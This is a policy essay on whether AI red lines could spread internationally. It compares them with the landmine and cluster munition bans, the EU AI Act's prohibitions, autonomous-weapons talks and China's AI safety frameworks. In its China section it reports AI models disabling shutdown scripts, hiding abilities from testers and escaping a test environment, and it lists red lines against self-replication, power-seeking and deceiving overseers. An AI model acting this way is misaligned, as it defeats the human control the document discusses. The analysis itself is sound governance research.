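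Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% threshold to hold everywhere. In their model the critical share depends partly on how many past encounters people remember, and it rises if people are attached to the old convention. Attachment was weak in the experiment because participants were naming a stranger's face and just wanted to match their partners. A government that gives up mass surveillance loses something it values, and matching other governments may not make up for that loss.

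The participants also had equal power and did not know how large their group was. Governments know who has signed a treaty, and most would weigh an American signature more heavily than one from Iceland. The experiment is good evidence that a committed minority can tip a group abruptly, but a quarter of the UN, about 48 states, has no special significance for an AI red line.

### Bans that spread because great powers opposed them

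The United States, Russia and China all opposed the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Most accounts of norms either attribute a norm's success to a great power's backing or explain how it survived without that backing. Petrova goes further, arguing that norms can also take off because great powers oppose them.

The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions both began in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states decide by consensus, so any major military power could block a ban. When it became clear in April 1996 that the forum would not prohibit landmines, Canada invited like-minded states to separate talks. Full participants in the first conference had to commit to working for a legally binding ban, so governments that wanted something weaker could attend only as observers. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions ten years later. Thirty states backed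 an international agreement within ten days in November 2006, just before Norway's announcement.

Opposition from the great powers left these campaigns without leaders. Petrova argues that middle powers stepped in partly because they wanted to be seen as leaders, and that NGOs rewarded them with public praise instead of concentrating on shaming the states that lagged behind. She develops the point about status in the conference paper *Status-Seeking and Non-Hegemonic Normative Development*. The leading states could also refuse to compromise. When the United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea in September 1997, the other negotiators let it leave rather than agree.

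The landmine ban came about very quickly. Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, recalls that as late as 1994 all states agreed that landmines were legal. Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995, and the treaty opened for signature less than 32 months later. The campaign behind it had more than 1,400 member organisations in some 90 countries, compared with more than 90 organisations in total for the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

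Conditions in 2026 look somewhat similar. Trump's rejection of international control of AI in September left a leading role open, and Canada, Norway and South Africa were among the first signatories of that month's call for control of frontier AI. Canada and Norway had started the earlier treaty processes, and South Africa had helped to spread the landmine ban. But nobody has yet sent an invitation like Canada's, which made support for a prohibition a condition of taking part.

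### Would this work for superintelligence?

A prohibition on social scoring or police surveillance could spread in this way because it works in each country that adopts it, even if others do not. A ban on superintelligence depends on which countries join. If 150 states joined but the United States and China did not, nearly all of the companies that might build superintelligence could carry on.

A large number of signatories would also be easy to misread. States that joined the landmine treaty often had stockpiles to destroy, whereas most UN members have no project that a superintelligence ban would stop. They could sign without giving anything up, and some would enjoy the praise. The campaign might therefore reach 64 states faster than the landmine campaign did without getting any closer to stopping superintelligence projects.

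A treaty among middle powers could still have some effect on states outside it. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the American government felt compelled to explain why it needed landmines in Korea, which it would not have done without a norm against them. Embarrassment may lead a government to use landmines less often, which saves lives, but it would have to stop a superintelligence project altogether to be effective.

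Negotiators could instead write a treaty that takes effect only once named states have ratified it. The United States could then sign without fear of being bound while China was free, and vice versa. This solves the problem of who goes first, but it gives every named state a veto. The nuclear test ban treaty has such a list, which is why it is still not in force. Most nuclear powers comply with it anyway, so a superintelligence treaty that never took effect might still be worth more than one with 64 signatories that lacked the United States and China, the two states that matter most. Petrova's route is therefore promising for some uses of AI but poor for superintelligence, unless a middle-power treaty is designed from the start to bring in both countries.

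### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the most extensive set of binding AI prohibitions so far. It covers 27 countries. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the Act also applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems' outputs people use there. The European Commission's first draft, summarised in slides from the Council of the EU, had four prohibitions. The final law had eight, in force since February 2025, and a July 2026 amendment added two more.

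The eight, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces them, prohibit:

- manipulation that causes significant harm
- exploitation of people's age, disability or poverty
- social scoring
- predictions that a person will commit a crime, if they rest only on profiling
- face databases built by indiscriminate scraping of images
- emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
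- sorting people by their biometric data to infer race, beliefs or sexual orientation
- live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions

The draft prohibition of social scoring applied only to public authorities, but negotiators extended it to companies. Under the final text, a score is illegal only if it leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did.

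The rule on live face recognition is closer to a licensing system than to a red line. Police may use the technology to look for missing people and victims of trafficking, to prevent an imminent attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes. They need approval from a judge or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, so it does not restrict an intelligence service or a nuclear command.

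The two new prohibitions cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* notes that legislators acted after a public scandal over sexualised images, including some made with X's Grok, and that the scandal led several European regulators to open investigations. Keck and Sikkink's hypothesis about harm to vulnerable people would predict this response.

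Under the EU text on EUR-Lex, a company may not sell a system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its design and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Nobody has to prove that the company intended them. Legislators could use the same wording for another red line, self-replication, if someone can define it and test for it.

The same amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which govern AI in areas such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. The EU thus extended its prohibitions while delaying other rules under pressure to deregulate. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, concludes in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens the Act overall. EDRi also complains that European companies may still export systems that are illegal at home. The landmine treaty, by contrast, prohibits transfers as well as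 use. A government that regards a practice as wrong everywhere has no good reason to let its companies sell the tools for it abroad.

### American and Chinese statements on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was already US policy. The country's 2022 review of nuclear strategy had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision, and Britain and France made a similar pledge that year. China had not previously made such a commitment at that level.

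The statement is short, and neither side can check whether the other complies. It also covers only the decision itself. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a human president could give the order based on false information without breaking the agreement.

In late 2025 more than 100 states voted in the General Assembly for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States may still support human control over nuclear weapons but object to other states writing the rules for its arsenal.

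Far more than a third of UN members support the norm of human control over nuclear weapons, but most of the states that voted had no such weapons. The relevant group is the nine nuclear-armed states. Four of them, the United States, China, Britain and France, have accepted the principle. That is also more than a third, but Russia had made no comparable pledge by the time of the vote, and the norm would not achieve its purpose without Russia.

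### Where five red lines stand

Any count depends on what qualifies as adoption. For April 1996, Petrova counted only governments that wanted an immediate ban on landmines, not an eventual one. By that standard, signing the September call published by the President of Finland does not count as adopting an AI red line, because the call asks for testing and oversight, not a prohibition. Some signatories, including Germany and Spain, have nevertheless adopted a red line because they are bound by the EU's ban on social scoring.

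A government that requires tests expects companies to build AI systems and wants to know how they behave. It may even prefer testing because testing makes a ban seem unnecessary. Support for testing is therefore not a weaker form of support for a ban. A test enforces a red line only if the government has decided in advance that a system that fails must not be built or used.

| Red line | Binding law | Official endorsement | Critical states | Stage |
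|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI command of nuclear weapons | No treaty | American-Chinese statement (2024), British and French pledges, General Assembly resolution (2025) | Four of nine nuclear-armed states accept the principle | Emergence, well advanced |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | EU ban on social scoring; EU limits on live face recognition | UNESCO recommendation (2021) | China and the United States have no comparable national ban | Emergence; social scoring is ahead of surveillance |
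| AI that poses as a human | Mostly duties to disclose, in the EU, China and some US states | G20 principles (2019) | The United States and China accept disclosure in principle | Emergence; disclosure is spreading faster than prohibition |
| Self-replication and loss of control | No prohibition | Seoul ministers' statement (2024) names the danger | Neither the United States nor China backs a prohibition | Early emergence |
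| Development of superintelligence | None; bills in Britain and the United States | No government | The United States rejects a pause, Britain rejected a ban, China has endorsed none | Early emergence |

No red line in the table has reached a tipping point. Among AI prohibitions, only the proposed ban on autonomous weapons has a long record of votes by states.

The prohibition on social scoring comes closest to a tipping point by number of binding laws. The 27 EU members make up 14% of UN members, and Kazakhstan's AI law of November 2025 has a similar prohibition, which brings the total to at least 28 states. Petrova's cascades began at about 30 states. But the EU members adopted their ban in a single law, which is weaker evidence of momentum than 27 separate decisions would be. The UNESCO recommendation had 193 adopters but adds less than it might seem to, because the United States had left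 the organisation in 2018 and was not among them.

Impersonation is the one case in which a transparency rule comes close to a prohibition, because a company that must tell people they are talking to a machine may not let the machine pass as human. The EU's disclosure duties have applied since August 2026, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the revised rules. China has required labels on AI-generated content since 2025. California goes further for some purposes, and since 2019 has prohibited passing a bot off as human in order to sell something or influence a vote. Under the G20 principles, which both the United States and China endorsed, people should be aware when they interact with AI. A ban on impersonation may be the easiest red line for the two governments to agree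 on, though it would do little to prevent the dangers that most campaigners worry about.

Governments have agreed that AI self-replication is dangerous but have not agreed on a rule about it. Laws such as California's, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, would help reveal breaches if there were such a rule.

No state has adopted a ban on superintelligence. The first state to do so would matter most if it had something to give up. Britain, home of Google DeepMind, would therefore help the campaign more than a dozen countries without a frontier developer.

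## Autonomous weapons: the AI prohibition campaign with the longest record

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners have been asking states to ban these weapons since 2013. Well over a third of states now support some form of new rule, but there is still no treaty. Among AI campaigns, this one is the best test of whether wide support leads to a binding rule.

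### Thirteen years of talks

Human Rights Watch and other non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. Several of the founders had worked on the landmine ban. In May Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, asked governments to declare moratoria on autonomous weapons. By November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had agreed to discuss them. This was a fast start, but the landmine and cluster munition campaigns had both abandoned that forum.

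Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and an expert group took over in 2017. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that the group's members agree that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. It also reports growing support for a two-tier rule, which would ban weapons that nobody could use lawfully and limit the rest. But states never authorised the group to negotiate a treaty. Its task for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

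The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can hold up the work before discussion of weapons begins. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025) reports that some states have prevented debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, and that the parties struggled to find a delegation willing to chair their 2026 conference.

### A large majority in the General Assembly

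The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and the campaign's supporters have won every vote there. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all members, votes some weeks before the full Assembly. The figures give votes for, against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | What states decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | To collect governments' views in a report |
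| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | To hold talks in New York |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | To urge the Convention's parties to finish their draft |

Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) treated the 166 votes that December as a record and a reason to start work on a ban. States went a little further in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which mentioned "future negotiations". The committee vote in autumn 2026 was similar to earlier ones, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

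None of these resolutions prohibits anything, so the votes overstate support for a ban. Support falls as the request gets firmer. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count of 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reported that 76 states wanted to move to negotiations in September. That is 39% of UN members, still above the one-third mark that Finnemore and Sikkink proposed. Seventy of the 76 are parties to the Convention, which makes them a majority of the states entitled to decide.

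Support recently grew fast enough to look like a cascade, then almost stopped growing. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 parties that were ready to negotiate, almost exactly a third of the Convention's membership. WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation, reports that the number rose from over 40 to over 70 within one week of talks in March 2026, after a group of African states joined. Only a few more states had joined by September, and those still outside included the states with the most advanced weapons.

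### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Convention's parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. A clear majority backed the proposal early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted to finish the negotiations within a year.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text through the closed sessions at the end of the week. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), gives the same outcome.

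| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
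| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument |

By two in the morning, the majority had already dropped the promise of a binding text. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The expert group will now elaborate an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. States will then decide whether it binds them, and Russia and the United States will each be able to use a veto again.

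The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". That description has some merit, because the group's task now covers the instrument itself rather than only its elements. But the Secretary-General had asked states in 2023 to conclude a treaty by 2026, and they did not. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed to talk for a fourteenth year.

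### Why the majority did not get its treaty

Campaigners blame the consensus rule, and they are right about November 2026, since the proposal would have won a majority vote. However, supporters could take the talks out of the Convention and into the General Assembly, or hold them outside the UN, as Canada and Norway did in the earlier campaigns. The chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, warned in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. Yet Bruun and colleagues found that most states still preferred the Convention in 2025. These states presumably stay because the military powers are in it, and they seem to value the chance of a treaty with those powers more than a treaty without them.

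The deeper cause is therefore the opposition of the states that build autonomous weapons. The United States argued for voluntary norms at the conference, Russia maintained that existing law is enough, and The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists Israel with them as an opponent. But great-power opposition did not stop the landmine ban, and according to Petrova it helped. The difference is probably that autonomous weapons are more useful to armies. Most armies could manage without anti-personnel mines by the 1990s, but few want to give up autonomy during the drone war in Ukraine, where a weapon that can find its own target keeps working after the enemy has jammed its radio link.

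The war has also changed the governments that might lead a breakaway. Finland was one of the 42 states Brazil spoke for in September 2025, two months after it gave notice that it was leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A government in that position has much more reason to want rules that bind Russia than rules that bind only itself and its allies. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, judged that states had some common ground but needed more political will and leadership.

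The expert group has spent much of its time on definitions. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most others wanted to drop it, because a weapon that wounds people or destroys objects might otherwise escape the rules. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, so that it would exclude guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and Britain, among others, replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it.

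States also disagree about the legal status of human control. Most accept the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria and Pakistan hold that the laws of war already require such control, which would make weapons without it illegal today, whereas the United States calls it useful guidance.

Bruun and colleagues trace the disputes over how to define autonomous weapons to states' interests in a broad or narrow rule. On that reading, the unclear definition is more a result of the deadlock than its cause. But the definition is also unclear because autonomy is a function rather than a type of object, as a mine is. The same drone may wait for an operator's approval in the morning and attack without it in the afternoon.

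The campaign also began in 2013 without identifiable victims, whereas the landmine campaign had thousands of amputees, some of whom campaigned themselves. The lack of victims may explain the slow early years, but it explains slow progress in 2026 less well. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes the weapons as "already a reality". Activists cited by the Associated Press say armies have deployed, in a few conflicts but not yet widely, drones that can strike targets independently.

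Victims of such weapons are hard to identify, however. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without a link to an operator, but did not establish that any drone had chosen and killed a person by itself. After an explosion, a drone's wreckage may not show whether a human aimed it or it aimed itself. The dispute over AI's role in the Minab strike is similar. Autonomous weapons may therefore kill many people without giving the campaign a clear case to cite.

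### Did the campaign copy the wrong model?

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against landmines and blinding lasers. They concluded that its strategy was unlikely to work because it followed these earlier successes too closely. Campaigners against landmines had shown that mines cannot tell a soldier from a child, and campaigners against autonomous weapons said much the same about those weapons. This will always be true of mines, but whether it is true of software depends on the state of the technology, so a defence ministry can answer that the next version will make the distinction better than a frightened soldier does.

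Rosert and Sauer therefore preferred the argument that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, even if the machine makes no mistakes. They also recommended that states accept a duty to keep humans in control of the use of force, whatever the weapon, instead of banning a category of weapon. Such a ban needs a boundary around the category, and autonomy doesn't have one. They wanted the campaign to reconsider its choice of forum as well.

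Campaigners can reply that they had already moved in this direction. In 2019 they proposed a treaty with a general duty to maintain meaningful human control, supported by specific prohibitions. They now also object to "digital dehumanisation", meaning reducing people to data for a machine to process, which is close to an argument from dignity. Stop Killer Robots answers the charge that the strategy cannot win over states with something to lose, pointing out that some governments in the coalition for negotiations have declared a military interest in the weapons. As for where to negotiate, Stop Killer Robots (2026) advised governments in August to try the Convention once more and reminded them of a procedural option if consensus failed.

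The lack of a treaty fits Rosert and Sauer's forecast but only partly supports their advice. The campaign had largely adopted the argument and the kind of rule they recommended, but Russia still would not accept the word "negotiate", and a better argument can do little to move a delegation that has no instructions to negotiate. Their advice on forums is better supported, since Russia could not have stopped talks outside the Convention.

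### The American reversal on military AI

Between 2024 and 2025 the United States hardened its position on military AI in general, not only on autonomous weapons. In 2024 it voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject. On 6 November 2025 the First Committee approved a similar text by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted against it, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

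American diplomats said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Little in it fits that description. States urged one another to address the opportunities and dangers of military AI, and asked the Secretary-General to organise a three-day exchange of views. Klare connects the American objection with President Trump's aim of winning a race for "global dominance" in AI.

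President Biden's government had also opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons and promoted voluntary principles for military AI instead, so in that respect the reversal was smaller than it looks. The United States had, however, become less willing to discuss the subject at the UN at all. It voted for talks in 2024 and called them a step towards central control the next year, so it had not internalized much of the norm, and campaigners who had counted the 2024 vote as progress lost that progress after one election. The resolution passed easily without the United States, but a rule on military AI that excludes the country would not bind one of the states it most needs to restrain.

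### Which lessons apply to frontier AI

If 160 states voted in the General Assembly for safe and controllable AI, campaigners for red lines would still know little about how many would accept a prohibition. It would be more useful to count the states that back negotiations on a binding text, and to list the developers' home governments separately. CeSIA chose a forum without a veto, hoping that an Assembly resolution would open negotiations. But if governments then sent the drafting to a body that works by consensus, the United States or China could block the phrase "red lines", as Russia did with "prohibitions and restrictions".

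Talks on AI red lines are also likely to bring a dispute over definitions like the one over "lethal", because governments with large AI companies will have reasons to prefer narrow definitions of terms such as self-replication. Before talks begin, campaigners could agree among themselves on the minimum they would accept, a step the organisers of the Global Call have left for later.

Other parts of the record are less discouraging for frontier AI. An army that uses autonomous weapons expects the enemy to suffer most of the harm, whereas an AI system that escapes control endangers the country that built it. The Russian delegation in Geneva had no comparable reason to fear its own weapons. If Washington and Beijing believe that loss of control is a danger, they have a common interest in preventing it, which they do not have in limiting drones.

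Compliance may also be easier to check for frontier AI than for autonomous weapons. A software update can remove the human operator from a drone, and an inspector could not see the change from outside. Training a frontier model still takes large data centres with specialised chips, which are hard to hide. The governments that opposed the weapons treaty want to use the weapons themselves, whereas private companies build most frontier AI, and some of their leaders have asked for international rules. A government could begin restraining these companies through its own law, without waiting for 127 other governments to agree.

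## How China and other non-Western states adapt and contest AI safety norms

A government that dislikes part of a proposed norm can fight it word by word, as Russia did in Geneva, or adopt it in an altered form. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should "always remain under human control". Campaigners for AI red lines say the same, but China signed neither the September call nor the Paris Call, and it founded its own AI organisation in the same month as Xi's speech.

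The spiral model would place China at some stage of adopting a norm that others have written. But research on how norms spread in Asia suggests that the governments receiving a norm may also help to write it.

### How local actors reshape a foreign norm

In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), the political scientist Amitav Acharya criticised earlier scholars for treating the spread of norms as teaching good global norms to replace bad local habits. He proposed an alternative called norm localization, in which local actors reshape a foreign norm to fit local beliefs and practices. They prune the norm, keeping the elements that fit and rejecting the rest, and graft what remains onto norms that people already hold. Outsiders can also do some grafting, as when campaigners present red lines as human rights law, but local people lead the process of localization.

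Acharya expects localization under four conditions:

- Existing local norms are strong, but people find them inadequate for a new problem.
- Credible insiders promote the foreign idea, and nobody can dismiss them as agents of foreigners.
- The foreign norm has parts that fit onto a local one, and it can lose other parts without losing its core.
- Borrowing the norm helps local beliefs or institutions win recognition abroad.

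The main example comes from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Between 1986 and 1990, Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders proposed a security organisation for Asia and the Pacific, modelled on the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe. The European states there inspected one another's military activities under binding rules and tied security to human rights. ASEAN's members preferred informal talks, avoided military cooperation with one another and officially wanted to keep outside powers at a distance. They also disliked outsiders telling them what to do.

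Think tanks from the region then rewrote the proposal through their network. They kept the principle that security talks should include adversaries, but dropped the legal obligations and the link to domestic politics. The revised proposal led to the ASEAN Regional Forum, which first met in 1994 with China and the United States among its members. The forum had no inspectors, and ten years later it still had no secretariat. The foreign idea also changed local practice, because ASEAN gave up its aim of excluding outside powers.

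A second proposal, made in 1998 by the Thai foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, failed. He wanted ASEAN's members to discuss one another's domestic affairs when these harmed their neighbours. This clashed directly with ASEAN's most important norm, the rule against interference, so little of the proposal could be grafted onto existing norms.

China at first feared that its neighbours would use the ASEAN Regional Forum to gang up on it over disputed territory. By the late 1990s, its officials were telling Acharya that they preferred cooperative security to a balance of power. This is a hopeful precedent for AI, but ASEAN won over members like China partly by dropping inspections. A duty to test AI systems might work without inspections, but a ban on superintelligence probably would not, because a country would have little reason to comply if it could not check that its rival was complying.

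### Rules against domination, and two kinds of dispute

States can also create their own norms. In *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders*, Acharya calls this norm subsidiarity when weaker states do it to protect themselves from domination, neglect or abuse by stronger ones. At the 1955 Bandung conference of Asian and African states, Jawaharlal Nehru led a group of governments in opposing Cold War alliances in their regions, especially the American-backed one in Southeast Asia. These governments could not stop the great powers from forming alliances, but they could make joining one look like giving up independence.

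The nearest equivalent in AI is the claim that every country has an equal right to develop the technology and that no country may cut off another's supplies. China, the most prominent advocate of this claim, fits the concept awkwardly because it is weaker than the United States in advanced chips but far stronger than nearly all the states it claims to speak for. The paper *Alternate Norms* gives a less flattering explanation, in which powerful states build parallel norms and institutions to gain primacy.

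The German political scientist Antje Wiener studies disputes over norms, which she calls contestation. Her work began with cases in which states, mostly "Eastern" or "Southern", refused to comply with liberal norms because they doubted the norms' moral validity. *The Concept of Contestation of Norms* (Wiener 2020) distinguishes reactive contestation, which is objecting to a norm, from the less frequent proactive contestation, in which people engage critically with a norm to clarify its meaning or agree on how to implement it.

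A closely related distinction is between disputes over a norm's validity and disputes over its application. A government disputes the validity of a limit on AI research if it denies anyone's right to impose one. The dispute is about application if the government accepts the norm of human control but denies that an American company may decide how fast everyone should develop AI. In *Contesting Contestation*, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff find that disputes over validity are more dangerous to a norm's strength, since disputes over application can make the norm clearer.

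### China's documents from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. It includes a demand that AI always remain under human control, but much of it concerns relations between states. China asks AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. It asserts that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes exclusive blocs, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", by which it mainly means American export controls. It also supports UN discussions on an international institution for AI.

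Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan for winning the AI race. Only one of the Chinese plan's thirteen points deals mainly with safety. Most of the others concern infrastructure, data, open-source software, standards and help for developing countries. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

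On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian states. The UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the members want to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but their aims do not include any prohibition.

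Loss of control gets much more attention in the technical documents, which come from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The stated purpose of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was to implement Xi's initiative. According to The Straits Times, the framework does not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control.

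In version 2.0, published in September 2025, the committee added that such a system might appear after a sudden leap in intelligence. It also made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the document as evidence of growing concern among the technical experts and policy advisers behind it. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance.

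A third version replaced it on 14 September 2026, and the tone changed again. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as something that has partly happened already. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment to attack real systems. The last of these matches the July attack on Hugging Face, though the committee names no company. The committee also warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and asks whether this could outpace people's ability to foresee and control it.

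TC260 now wants China to study consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. This is probably the closest that its three frameworks, none of which is a law, come to an AI red line. But TC260 asks only for study, and in the same sentence it calls innovation in AI the first priority.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Six months before the first framework, Chinese and Western scientists agreed in Beijing on what advanced AI systems must not do. They met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened. The first meeting was at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, and later ones were in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

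The Beijing statement of March 2024 sets five red lines:

- **Replication and improvement:** no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- **Power-seeking:** no system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
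- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

The scientists also proposed that governments register models above certain computing power or capability thresholds. In Venice in September 2024, they asked developers to show that their systems would not cross red lines. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines for which other countries could verify compliance.

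The Chinese participants are well placed as insiders in Acharya's sense. Yao is among the country's most respected computer scientists, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired an expert committee that advises the government on AI governance. The first Chinese framework and the Beijing statement both include self-replication and power-seeking among the dangers of AI. This overlap is only weak evidence of influence, because Chinese experts could have found the same ideas in English-language research or in the discussions around Bletchley. An account from someone who helped draft the framework would be stronger evidence.

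The scientists wrote their statement as prohibitions, each beginning with the words "No AI system", while the government's TC260 documents treat the same behaviours as risks for developers to reduce. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes a five-level scale of risk, from low to extremely serious. A red line would require a company to stop at a defined point rather than adjust its precautions to the level of risk.

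### What China kept, dropped and added

| Treatment | Element | Form in the Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Human control | A principle in the 2023 initiative and in Framework 3.0 |
| Kept | Self-replication, deception, resistance to shutdown | Named as dangers, with recent incidents as examples |
| Weakened | Limits that stop development | Risk levels, safeguards, study of norms for catastrophic risk |
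| Weakened | Outside inspection | Developers may commission outside assessments |
| Dropped | Independent campaigners as watchdogs | Government, companies and approved experts share the work |
| Added | Sovereignty and development | Respect for national laws, equal rights to AI, innovation first |
| Added | Control of content | Illegal output counts as a safety risk |
| Added | Security of supply | Foreign export controls count as a safety risk |

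Some of this grafting is easy in Chinese because *anquan* means both safety and security. Officials can put an AI that copies itself in the same category as a hacked power station or a banned political text. TC260 warns that bad training data or an attack can lead a model to produce illegal information, which in China includes calls to subvert state power. A foreign diplomat who agrees with a Chinese colleague that AI *anquan* is important may be agreeing to something broader than they intended.

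TC260's addition of export controls is more obviously political. It argues that countries that block the supply of chips and software create a risk for AI systems. A laboratory that cannot get updates may be less secure. But export controls also slow the development of powerful models in China, which a campaigner against superintelligence might count as a safety benefit.

TC260 also describes AI in older political language. Framework 3.0 opens its principles with a view of security as common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable, a formula that Xi introduced in 2014. The word "cooperative" recalls the cooperative security that Chinese officials came to accept in the ASEAN Regional Forum. Chinese leaders also often speak of holding a "bottom line", and the committee uses this phrase for risks to both national security and human survival. The government could easily build on the phrase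 to set a red line if it ever wanted one.

### Why China did not sign the September call

China does not appear to have joined the September call, which remains open to other leaders. Its government has given no clear public reason. Disagreement about human control cannot be the main reason, because both sides affirm human control, and the call also endorses China's concern about unequal access to AI.

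Some of the specific demands would be harder for China to accept. The signatories want independent evaluators to have enough access to assess a model's risks, and they want an international institution that can enable verification. China had founded its own institution two months earlier, and TC260 presents it as the authoritative platform for cooperation. A state can still join that institution and support the call, as Kazakhstan did when it signed the Shanghai agreement in July and the call in September.

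The call was also badly timed, coming nine days after Dario Amodei published his essay in favour of slowing down, which he said would need China's cooperation. In the same essay, he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Amodei wanted their country to slow down and stay behind. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Castillo and Chan (2026) in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. TC260 published its warning about self-improving AI on the same day.

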